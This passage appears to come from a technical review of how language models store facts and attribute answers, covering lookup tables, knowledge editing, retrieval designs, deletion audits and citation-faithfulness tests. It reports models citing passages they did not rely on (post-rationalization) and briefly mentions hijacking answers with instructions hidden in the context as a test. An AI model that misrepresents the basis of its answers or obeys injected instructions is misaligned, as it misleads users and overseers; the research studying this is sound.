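| Test | Content | Experts only | With table | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | 5.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | 3.7 |
| MMLU | Exams in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | 3.0 |
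| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | 2.4 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | 1.9 |
| PopQA | Facts about people, places and works | 19.2 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4, which is the gain on a corrected version of the test.

Surprisingly, the table of stored phrases helped least on the two tests of plain factual recall. There were exceptions, such as C-Eval, a set of Chinese exams, where scores rose by 4.7. Cheng and colleagues explain the gains in reasoning by saying that the table saves the model work. An ordinary model uses several layers to combine the words of a name such as "Diana, Princess of Wales". With the table, hidden states in layer 5 most resembled those in about layer 12 of the model without it, which leaves more layers for everything else.

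Enlarging the table to 18.5 billion parameters, with no extra compute per token, raised TriviaQA to 51.8 and PopQA to 21.2. So rarely used parameters added factual knowledge here too, though adding 12.8 billion of them raised the scores by only one or two points. Cheng and colleagues suspect that the larger table needed more training.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also suppressed the table's output in a trained model. The model kept only 29–44% of its original scores on factual tests, but 81–93% on reading tests, which supply the relevant passage. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

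The comparison with the expert-only model makes this doubtful. Without the table, the model kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, which for the 26.7-billion-parameter version would mean a fall from 50.7 to about 15. Yet the model that never had a table scored 48.8, so the 36-point drop can't all come from facts that only a table could hold. More likely, the rest of the model learned to rely on the table for processing it would otherwise have done itself, such as recognizing names. A model that no longer recognizes "Australia" properly can't recall its capital, wherever it stores the fact. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model never trained without the table, and that this mismatch may add noise to the results.

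Training a model with its table sometimes removed would reduce this problem, as would testing it on questions that describe each subject without giving the answer. If the scores still collapsed, missing names would be a less likely explanation.

### Editing entries in a table

Cai, Wei and colleagues (*EngramEdit*, October 2026) changed facts in LongCat-Flash-Lite through a lookup table. The model has 31.4 billion of its 68.5 billion parameters in such tables. It has no gate and averages the vectors for the last two, three and four tokens with the current token's vector before the first layer. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have related designs.

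Their method resembles ROME, the editing method for feed-forward layers. It finds a vector that makes the model give the new answer when added at the last token of the subject's name, both in the original prompt and in four rewordings. It then divides this vector among the n-grams that end there by minimizing

‖AU − B‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

Each row of A marks the n-grams in one wording, and the same row of B holds the change needed for that wording. U contains the update uⱼ for each n-gram. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common n-grams, because the model also looks them up when processing unrelated texts.

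After 2,000 edits, the model preferred the new answer on 99.5% of the edited prompts and 97.0% of rewordings that the method had not used. The edits created 9,253 updates. Disabling each fact's updates, 4.7 on average, reversed the model's preference on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts where the edit had succeeded. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen updates reversed none, but this is a weak control because most of those updates presumably belonged to n-grams that weren't in the prompt.

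The experiment shows that the model uses the updates, but not where it stored the original fact. Cai and colleagues point out that the original entries stayed active throughout, so disabling an update removes the edit without changing the underlying memory. Hase and colleagues similarly found that in dense models, editing a location that tracing does not single out can still change a fact.

The failures show that the updates are tied to phrases more than to facts. About 2% of the new rewordings contained none of the n-grams updated for their fact, and these accounted for half of the failures on rewordings. The edits also turned 567 of 17,534 correct answers about other facts into wrong ones. In about 80% of those cases, the only updates the model looked up for the prompt had been made for some other edit.

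### From a row back to the training text

A researcher with the training data could list every document that contains "capital of Australia" and therefore triggered a lookup of that phrase's rows. With a learned router, such an exact list would require saved versions of the model. But listing the documents that contain the phrase does not show which one produced the entry, because every occurrence updates the same rows, and the finished rows keep only the combined effect of encyclopedia articles, quizzes and hotel listings. The list would also omit a page that says "Australia governs itself from Canberra", which supports the answer but does not update the rows for "capital of Australia".

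Unrelated phrases also change those rows. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 16 billion pairs, far more than a table has rows, so different n-grams share rows. Two phrases rarely share all eight of their rows, so the model can tell them apart, but each row still combines updates from several phrases.

Developers have little reason to remove the collisions. In *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory*, Lin (2026) gave the 100,000 most frequent n-grams of each length their own rows in a small model. The loss was 4.480 with these rows and 4.481 without them, which is well within the variation between runs. A private row would still combine every occurrence of its phrase, and its effect on an answer would depend on matrices and later layers trained on all the data.

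A memory entry can keep its source if it is written directly instead of learned through training. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) combines two trained memories with a separate list of facts. Each item holds a question, its answer and a record of the source, and can be added without training. If the system accepts an item as relevant, it copies the stored answer, so the source record applies to that answer. The two trained memories learned from Wikipedia, but their parameters contain no such record.

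## Connecting a model to documents outside its weights

Like the separate list of facts in Mixture-of-Memories, a retrieval system stores text whose source can be logged, but it can hold whole libraries. How a retrieved passage helps explain the answer depends on where the passage enters the model.

### Finding the passages

A retrieval system first splits documents into passages, because a whole book is too long to feed to a model and covers too much to match one question. The passages often overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. *SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) uses blocks of 1,024 tokens that begin 512 tokens apart. Most sentences therefore appear in two blocks, and a test that removes a sentence has to remove it from both.

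The system then builds an index. A word index lists the passages that contain each word, and the usual scoring rule for it is BM25. With common settings, a passage's score is a sum over the words t in the query:

score = Σ idf(t) · 2.2n / (n + 1.2(0.25 + 0.75 · length / average length))

Here n is how often t occurs in the passage, and idf(t) is larger for rarer words. In a passage of average length, one occurrence of "Australia" adds 1 × idf to the score, two add 1.375 × idf and ten add 1.96 × idf, so further repetition soon adds little.

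A vector index relies on an embedding model, which turns each passage and query into a vector. The system ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the query's. This can match "capital" with "seat of government", though they share no words. Comparing the query with every vector would be slow, so large systems search approximately. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) grouped its vectors into 4,096 clusters and searched only the 32 nearest to the query. A better match may be in a cluster the search skipped, so a document missing from the results may still be relevant.

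### Passages in the prompt

*A Survey on Knowledge-Oriented Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Cheng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that the best passages can enter the model at its input, in its middle layers or at its output. The simplest method is to paste them into the input next to the question, which works even with commercial models whose weights are private. Researchers at Facebook introduced this method in 2020 under the name retrieval-augmented generation. The log shows which passages the model had available, but finding out whether it used them requires a separate test.

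Early systems searched once, with the user's question as the query. Today an agent usually runs the search. The model writes a query, reads the results, and either searches again or answers. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) surveys this shift. The shift makes tracing harder because a document can affect the answer by affecting the next query. Suppose an agent finds a page about Australia's parliament leaving Melbourne in 1927, searches for where it went, and finds "Canberra" on a second page. The first page doesn't name Canberra, but the agent might not have found the second page without it.

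### Passages in the middle layers

RETRO, the best-known design of the second kind, comes from Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021), in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*. It works as follows:

1. RETRO cuts the text so far into chunks of 64 tokens.
2. BERT, an older language model whose parameters stay fixed, turns each chunk into a vector, and a search finds the most similar chunks in a database.
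3. The search returns each match together with the 64 tokens that follow it in its original document.
4. A small encoder turns these passages into hidden states.
5. While the model predicts the next chunk, every third layer from the sixth onward attends to those hidden states.

RETRO's database held 1.75 trillion tokens, and searching it took about 10 milliseconds. The model performed about as well as GPT-3 on a large mixed collection of text, with 25 times fewer parameters.

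Each chunk attends directly only to the passages that its predecessor retrieved. But ordinary attention carries information forward from earlier chunks, so a prediction can depend on every passage retrieved so far. In a text of 2,048 tokens, the last chunk may draw on 31 sets of passages, so a log that lists only the latest set would be incomplete. With retrieval off, the model performs only slightly worse than an ordinary transformer, so its weights evidently still hold much of the information needed for its predictions.

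Newer designs let the language model do the searching as well. *ImpRAG* (2025) divides a Llama 3 model into three groups of layers and has the middle group attend to the retrieved passages. In *Retrieval from Within* (2026), the attention that reads stored passages also scores them for retrieval, using the same vectors for both. These systems search with internal states instead of a written query, so an investigator can't read what the model was looking for, as they could with an agent that writes its queries.

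### Passages in the output distribution

A nearest-neighbor language model changes only the final probabilities. Khandelwal and colleagues ran a trained model over a collection of text and stored one entry for every token. Its key is a vector the model computed from the preceding text, and its value is the token itself. One entry might pair the vector for "Parliament House is in" with "Canberra". Each entry belongs to one place in one document, unlike a row in an Engram table, which combines every occurrence of a phrase.

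To predict a token, the system computes the same kind of vector for the current text and finds the k entries with the nearest keys. It gives an entry at distance d a weight proportional to exp(−d), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. The probability p_kNN of a token is the total weight of the entries that store it. The system then mixes this with the model's own probability:

p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM

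Suppose the three nearest entries for "The capital of Australia is" lie at distances 1, 2 and 3, λ is 0.25, and the model alone gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.4:

| Entry | exp(−distance) | Weight | Next token | Added to p("Canberra") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.67 | Canberra | 0.166 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.24 | Sydney | 0 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.09 | Canberra | 0.023 |

Before rounding, the first and third weights add up to 0.755, so

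p = 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.189 + 0.300 = 0.489

The named entries supply 0.189 of the 0.489, or 39%, and the first entry alone supplies 34%. This division is exact, whereas direct logit attribution needs an approximation to divide a score among experts.

Even so, an entry's share does not measure how much the prediction depends on it. If an operator deletes the first entry, the next nearest one joins the retrieved set. Suppose this new entry lies at distance 4 and stores "Sydney". The weights are again 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, but now only the middle entry stores "Canberra". The probability of "Canberra" falls to 0.361, a drop of 0.128, which is smaller than the 0.166 that the first entry contributed.

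The split is also an incomplete account of where the answer came from. The other 61% comes from a network that learned from text, and the split doesn't trace that share to any of it. The same network produced the vectors, so its training also determined that the first entry was at distance 1 and not 5. Different training text would have changed the distances, and with them the entries that get credit. Khandelwal and colleagues showed how much the vectors matter by taking the keys from different points in the model's last layer. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, which is 10 when a model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. With the same stored text, perplexity ranged from 16.06 to 17.14 depending on the keys, compared with 17.96 without a datastore.

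A retrieved entry can help a model predict the next word without being evidence for the statement that word completes. In one example, a passage about a mushroom ends "In age, it", and the correct next word is "develops". The nearest entry came from a description of a different fungus, which "develops" something at maturity, so it can't confirm anything about the first mushroom.

The method improved predictions. A datastore of about 3 billion tokens lowered the perplexity of a model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia from 19.59 to 13.73. Training the same kind of model on all 3 billion tokens gave 15.17. But a datastore with an entry for every token takes up a lot of space. A billion vectors of 2,048 numbers, the upper limit in Min and colleagues' experiments, need about 4 terabytes at two bytes per number, before compression.

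Recent work tries to avoid the nearest-neighbor search. Lu and colleagues trained the two neural memories in Mixture-of-Memories to imitate a nearest-neighbor system's probabilities. The complete system produced its first token about three times as fast as systems that used nearest-neighbor search or put passages in the prompt. But the neural memories keep no source records, so the system loses the traceability of nearest-neighbor search.

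### What a system should log

A link that nobody can reproduce is hard to check. To rerun an answer later with a passage removed, an investigator needs more than a list of web addresses:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Every query in order, as text or as a vector | An agent's later searches depend on its earlier results |
| Each passage exactly as the model received it, with its source and date | Pages and collections change |
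| Ranks and scores, including passages that just missed selection | Removing a passage may bring in the next one |
| Versions of the collection, index, embedding model and language model | A change to any of them can alter the ranking or the answer |
| Score thresholds and the rule for when nothing passes them | The system may have used a poor match |
| The full prompt and sampling settings, or λ and the distances in a nearest-neighbor model | The rerun has to differ only in the passage removed |

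A retrieval log needs to include the rule for failed searches, which is easy to overlook. For their study of deletion, *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) saved the candidates from each search. Their system required a similarity of at least 0.6 but returned the closest entry even if none reached that threshold. Without the similarity scores and this rule, a poor match in the log would look like a good one. The log also needs the formula that uses λ, because Khandelwal and colleagues multiply the neighbors' probability by λ, while Min and colleagues multiply the model's probability by it.

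### Keeping restricted text out of the weights

A search collection is easy to edit, so a developer may want to choose which texts to train on and which only to retrieve. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) notes that designs such as RETRO suggest that retrieval can supply some of the knowledge that parameters would otherwise store.

Min and colleagues applied this idea to copyright. They trained SILO, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, on public-domain text and permissively licensed software, and kept copyrighted books, news and private emails in a datastore. They compared it with Pythia, a model of similar size trained mostly on text with restrictive or unclear licenses. Lower perplexity is better:

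| Text | SILO alone | With a passage in the prompt | With nearest neighbors | Pythia alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 23.3 | 16.8 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 19.4 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 18.6 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
| Average of eight kinds of text | 19.0 | 16.9 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, nearest-neighbor retrieval closed about 90% of the gap between SILO and Pythia. The average makes the result look better than it was, because SILO with a datastore did much better than Pythia on news, emails and clinical notes, but most of the gap remained on books. The comparison also favored SILO, since each test gave it a datastore of the same kind of text and gave Pythia none. When Min and colleagues gave Pythia a datastore too, it beat SILO. Both retrieval methods also made the model considerably slower.

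To test the effect of deleting text from the datastore, Min and colleagues measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter books, first with the other six in the datastore and then with none of the series. Average perplexity was 12.9 with the other six and 16.5 without them, compared with 17.4 for SILO alone. Removing the series undid 80% of the improvement, and the rest presumably came from books outside the series. Deleted text can no longer contribute to predictions, though a review that quotes it still can. Min and colleagues also stress that a datastore does not remove the need for permission to use copyrighted work.

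### Training a model to look facts up

SILO separates texts by license, so its weights still learn the facts in the permitted text. Limited-memory language models instead separate facts from everything else. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. These facts became 54.6 million database entries, each with an entity, a relation and a value, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra).

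The training text contains a lookup wherever such a fact occurs, and the loss excludes the value that the lookup returns. The model therefore learns to look up the capital of Australia but is not directly trained to memorize the returned value. When it later writes about Australia, it generates the lookup, the system finds the closest entry, and the model continues from that entry's value. The model, which has 382 million parameters, scored 31.9% on FactScore, the share of claims in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. An ordinary model trained on the same text scored 14.0%, and Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters scored 34.0%.

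Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Co-LMLM*, replaced the written lookup with a marker. The hidden state at the marker serves as the query, and each entry is a short span of text linked to the document it came from. Training minimizes

L = L_text + 0.25 L_match

L_text is the usual prediction loss, excluding the marked spans. L_match falls as the hidden state at a marker becomes more similar to the vector for a question about that fact than to the vectors for other questions. The store held about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone, and 2.2 billion with general web text included.

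They tested a version with 360 million parameters, trained on web text, with the Wikipedia store on and off:

| Test | Ordinary model | Store on | Store off |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 18.6 | 36.9 | 9.2 |
| PopQA | 18.9 | 50.6 | 17.3 |
| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5 | 54.5 | 33.3 |
| FactScore | 11.9 | 33.3 | 16.2 |

The drop shows that the answers rely on the store. Feldman and colleagues also read it as evidence that knowledge has moved there from the weights, but the ordinary model is a better guide to what the weights would otherwise have held. On PopQA, the model without its store does nearly as well as the ordinary model, so its weights seem to hold about as many of these facts. The results on TriviaQA and T-REx fit the claim better, although blocking the markers also puts the model in a situation it never trained for, as with Engram's table.

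The link to a source document helps trace errors. Most of the model's mistakes on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry, fewer from failing to search, and very few from misusing a correct entry. Forcing a search before each answer raised scores by up to 9.3 points.

General language skills suffered little in either study, but the method has other drawbacks. It requires marking facts throughout the training text, and the written lookups add tokens. Zhao and colleagues' format also covers only facts about entities. On T-REx, an ordinary GPT-2 model with four Wikipedia articles in its prompt scored 75.8, while a limited-memory model of the same size scored 58.7. Further training changes the hidden states that serve as keys, and Feldman and colleagues leave open how to adapt the store afterward. The largest model that either study trained from scratch with this method had 382 million parameters,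 so it is unclear how well the method works at the size of current commercial models.

### What deleting an entry does

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on fictional authors by removing the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never seen them, and the model's other abilities did not decline. Deletion can therefore work, but a single test statistic for the whole set doesn't explain why the model still gives a particular answer after deletion.

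Raeesi and Roed asked a released limited-memory model about each fact under three conditions: with the database intact, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and retrieval off. To delete a fact, they removed its entry and every version that used another name for the same subject or relation. Across 12,228 trials, the model gave the deleted answer only 0.11% of the time with retrieval off.

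The audit's 0.11% with retrieval off is far below the 38.5% that Zhao and colleagues measured on T-REx without the database. The two tests use different questions, and some T-REx statements may be easy to guess. In the audit's example run with retrieval off, the lookup returned "unknown", which may have discouraged the model from answering from memory. The 0.11% is therefore only weak evidence that the weights hold almost none of these facts.

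With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7% of trials on the released database and in 13.6% on a small database with many paraphrases. On the small database, the model had answered only about 33% of the questions correctly before the deletion, so it still gave about two fifths as many correct answers afterward.

Raeesi and Roed deleted the database entry that names Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States. Another entry still described the city as the seat of the U.S. government, and the model still answered correctly. In a different database, the closest remaining entry was about the largest American city, and the model named New York as the capital. To remove a fact reliably, an operator would have to find its paraphrases as well as its aliases, and let the search return nothing when no good match remains.

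## Testing whether an answer relied on the document it cites

A retrieval log lists the passages a model received, while a citation suggests that a statement came from a particular passage. When a model writes "Canberra is the capital of Australia [2]", it may have relied on passage 2, or it may have written the sentence from its weights and then cited a passage that agrees with it. The passage supports the sentence in both cases, so a reader can't tell which happened by checking the citation.

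### Checking support

Human reviewers can read the cited source to check whether it supports a statement. In a protocol called Attributable to Identified Sources, they first decide whether the statement needs a source, and then whether the cited source agrees with it. Human review is slow, so many systems use an entailment model, a classifier that judges whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025) joins all the passages that a statement cites into one text, and discards the statement unless the entailment model judges that the combined text implies it. Joining the passages matters when a statement combines facts from several of them.

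Unsupported citations are fairly common, and automated judges miss many of them. In *CITECHECK* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators checked statements from a Chinese question-answering system and found that the cited documents did not fully support about 9% of them. On a test set with equal numbers of supported and unsupported statements, GPT-4o accepted 96.2% of the supported ones and caught 71.6% of the unsupported ones, while DeepSeek-V3 caught 39.4% of the unsupported ones. If GPT-4o's rates held for 1,000 ordinary statements, 90 of them unsupported, it would catch 64, miss 26 and wrongly flag about 35 supported statements. Smaller models did better after training on examples, and Llama-3.1-8B reached an overall accuracy of 90.6%.

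Even a perfect check of whether a passage supports an answer would not show whether the model used the passage. A model that answers from its weights and then looks for a matching passage will tend to pick one that supports the answer, so its citation passes the check. The term "citation faithfulness" can hide this problem, because Xu and colleagues use it to mean only support, while other researchers reserve it for cases where the model also relied on the passage.

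### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The cited document is among those the model retrieved.
- The document supports the statement.
- The document had a causal effect on the statement.

A citation is faithful only if the document supports the answer and the model relied on the document to produce it. Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then searches for a document to cite, perhaps by matching words. Such a citation can still be correct. For example, a model that answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany may cite a page that says so, or a page that only praises Berlin's nightlife and doesn't support the answer.

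Their definition has testable consequences. If someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach it in another way. If someone adds irrelevant text and the answer stays the same, the citation should also stay the same.

Wallat and colleagues tested how irrelevant text affects the citations of Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to cite sources in its answers. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, appended each one to a different document and asked the question again. Among the new answers that repeated the phrase, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was random, 57% if it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% if the model had already cited it for something else. These rates include any citations that the model would have given the document without the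 added phrase.

### Planting four words, with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and proceeded as follows:

1. The model answers a question from five retrieved passages and ends every sentence with exactly one citation.
2. A program takes four consecutive words from one of these sentences, choosing the four with the most letters, and appends them to a passage that the sentence did not cite.
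3. The model answers again from the altered passages.
4. The program finds the new sentence that shares the most words with the original one and checks whether it cites the altered passage.

In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about the actor. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but now cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its input.

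The control measures how often the model cites the same passage without the planted words:

effect = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | words not planted)

On Natural Questions, a set of questions that real users asked, the results depended on the passage that received the words:

| Passage that receives the words | With the words | Without them | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
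| Retrieved but uncited | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting citations anywhere in the answer | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting only the matching sentence | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

For a retrieved but uncited passage, the control rate must be zero. Removing the four planted words restores the original input, and because the model always picks the most probable token, it repeats its original answer, which did not cite the passage for that sentence. A passage from another question changes the input even without the planted words, so Khan and Bhuyan had to run the control for those passages. Across all the models and datasets they tested, the models cited such a passage in only 17 of 7,625 control cases.

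The control matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. The experiment selected these passages because the original answer cited them, so their control rate is 100%. With the words planted, the model cited such a passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases across four datasets. Without the control, that could look like widespread post-rationalization, but subtracting the control rate gives an effect of −10 to −21 percentage points. The effect is negative because altering the input changed the answer and removed some existing citations, not because the planted words made the citations more faithful. Counting only citations in the matching sentence removes this problem and makes the effect positive again.

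Khan and Bhuyan also question Wallat and colleagues' decision to count only answers that repeat the planted phrase. Even when nothing was planted, 60–74% of the new answers contained the four-word phrase, because the model had originally written it.

### Agents trained to answer correctly

Three open search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, started from the same Qwen model. Their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan gave all four models the same passages and planted words in retrieved but uncited ones. The table lists the percentage of claims whose citation moved to the altered passage:

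| Model | Natural Questions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.0 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 2.9 |
| Search-R1 | 12.8 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 4.1 |
| ReSearch | 14.1 | 7.5 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| R-Search | 14.7 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 5.9 |

No agent did reliably better than the base model, which is unsurprising because the reward did not depend on which passage an agent cited. The only statistically significant difference was R-Search's higher rate on RAGTruth, which uses general web text instead of Wikipedia.

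The experiment could have missed a moderate improvement. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.9 points to a rise of 4.2. The agents also could not run their own searches, which their developers trained them to do, so their citations might be more or less faithful in normal use.

### What a moved citation leaves open

A moved citation is weaker evidence of post-rationalization than it may seem. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the altered passage contains the claim's words, so a model told to answer only from the passages might be following that instruction when it cites the altered one. They did not check by hand how often this explanation fits.

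The probe also doesn't test where the answer came from. It shows only how easily matching words attract a citation. In the Batman example, the article about Ledger was in the input both times, and the model may have taken the name from it each time before choosing a passage to cite. Testing this would require deleting or altering the article. The 86% of claims whose citation did not move to the altered passage are not evidence of reliance either, because a model that answers from its weights could still cite the best-matching passage every time.

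### Substituting a false fact

A more direct test changes the passages so that they conflict with what the model learned in training. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) looked for answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages and asked the question again. They attributed the answer to the passages if the model gave the false number, and to the model's weights if it repeated the original.

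When the passages gave 1967 as the year of the first iPhone, Qwen2.5-7B wrote that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. But when the passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, the model still wrote 1037 and cited two of the passages. The share of answers that came from a model's weights instead of the passages rose from 1.2% for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% for one with 14 billion, and it was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from the weights included a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages.

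The result depends heavily on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change in the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18–40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120–200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A date that is off by 150 years is implausible, so the test partly measures resistance to implausible claims. Smaller changes reduce this problem. The rate also depends on the prompt. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 5.4% when the prompt contained no example answers and 12.6% when it contained four.

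The edit has to change every copy of the fact. At first, Abbas and colleagues edited the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Some answers fit neither category. In about a quarter of its answers, the 14-billion-parameter model gave the false number but also mentioned the true one and said the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count these as answers from the passages. Leaving them out would raise the model's rate from 13.3% to 20.0%.

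The test shows how a model answers when the passages conflict with what it learned in training, whereas in ordinary use the two mostly agree. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the false passages on 191 of them. Similarly, a model that names Canberra as Australia's capital might still do so after the page it cites is deleted, but write "Sydney" if the page is edited to name Sydney. A claim that an answer relied on a document should therefore specify how the tester changed the document.

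### Looking for a cheaper detector

Abbas and colleagues used these results to test methods that do not require a second answer. They report the probability that a method rates a random answer from the model's weights as more suspicious than one from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. An entailment model averaged 0.51. They explain that when a model answers from its weights, it selects a passage that agrees with its answer.

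That explanation fits ordinary use but not their experiment. They had removed the true number from every passage, so the cited passage could not support an answer that gave that number. A good check of support should have rejected these citations, so the low score shows only that the entailment model fails to detect wrong numbers.

The best methods compared the model's probabilities for the disputed number with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79. If the passages barely change the probabilities, the model could probably have produced the number without them, but it may still have taken the number from the passages. Of the claims for which Qwen2.5-7B could produce the number unaided, this test attributed only 13.2% to the weights, compared with 2.9% of the others. Even at the detector's most precise setting, only about 45% of its flags were correct.

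### Deleting passages at random

To measure the effect of each passage, a tester can delete one at a time and see how much less probable the original answer becomes. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete many at once instead. Their method usually works on single sentences:

1. It makes a random version of the context, keeping each sentence with probability 1/2.
2. It computes the probability p that the model would write the original statement from this version.
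3. It converts p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. After repeating this, typically 32 times, it fits a linear formula that predicts the log-odds from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score.

Suppose sentence A names Canberra as the capital and sentence B says that parliament sits there:

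| Sentences kept | Probability of "Canberra" | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 3 |
| A only | 0.88 | 2 |
| B only | 0.50 | 0 |
| Neither | 0.27 | −1 |

The formula −1 + 3a + b fits these values exactly, where a is 1 if sentence A is present and 0 if not, and b does the same for sentence B. Sentence A gets a score of 3 and sentence B a score of 1. Real contexts have far more sentences, so the fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights and sets most to zero. This is why 32 deletions were enough for a context of 98 sentences, as long as the statement depended on only a few of them.

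The scores are useful when a single passage is responsible for the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hijacked the model's answers by hiding instructions in the context. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in 85% to 99% of cases, depending on the model and the attack.

ContextCite can miss indirect reliance. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old", the age follows from the birth year in the first sentence. ContextCite leaves that sentence in place while it tests the second, so it may find no source for the age.

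### Why redundant passages hide reliance

Now suppose that A and B both name the capital and that either one is enough. The log-odds are 3 if at least one sentence is present and −1 if both are missing. As with the earlier duplicate pages, deleting either sentence alone changes nothing, so both get a score of zero.

Random deletions do better because they sometimes remove both sentences. Without the penalty, the best linear fit gives each sentence a score of 2. This divides the credit fairly but describes the model poorly. The fit predicts log-odds of 4 with both sentences, 2 with one and 0 with neither, but the true values are 3, 3 and −1.

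This advantage disappears as the number of copies grows. A random deletion removes all m copies with probability 1/2ᵐ. With six copies, the chance that at least one of 32 deletions removes them all is about 40%, and with ten copies it is about 3%. If none does, every copy looks irrelevant. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their method to struggle with repeated information, and suggest setting aside a few deletions to check whether the scores predict their effects.

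*One Fact, Many Places* measured the effect of redundancy on 157 facts from long documents by masking either the passage marked as the source or all copies of the fact. It found an effect of more than 22 percentage points, while masking random lines covering the same area changed only 3.7–10.1% of answers. An investigator should therefore first look for passages that state the same fact, including paraphrases, and delete them together.

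Even then, an unchanged answer does not rule out reliance on the document, because the model's weights can contain the same information. Abbas and colleagues tested whether low ContextCite scores could identify which of Qwen2.5-7B's answers came from its weights. The method scored 0.507, close to guessing.

### How a model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find out what makes it write a citation marker. They asked simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied a single document. In one run the document gave the answer ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda"), and in another it stated a fact of the same form about something else. The instructions told the model to cite only information it had taken from the document.

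They then copied internal states from one run into the other, much as in causal tracing. After the answer, the model can either open a citation with "[" or end the sentence with a full stop. They measured how far each copied state shifted the model toward one or the other.

Citing depends on more than one component. Corrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for a citation, but restoring any one head typically recovered only 10–30%. Early on, the model seems to detect that "Uganda" occurs in both the document and the question. Copying the state at "Uganda" in the question from one run to the other was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question is identical in both runs. The state at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences.

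Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model may cite documents by matching names, in a process that runs in parallel with the one that produces the answer. This would explain why planted words attract citations. But their irrelevant documents did not mention the country in the question, so the comparison cannot show whether the model matched names or facts. An irrelevant document that names the country, such as one saying that Uganda exports coffee, would help distinguish the two. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may overlap more than they suggest.

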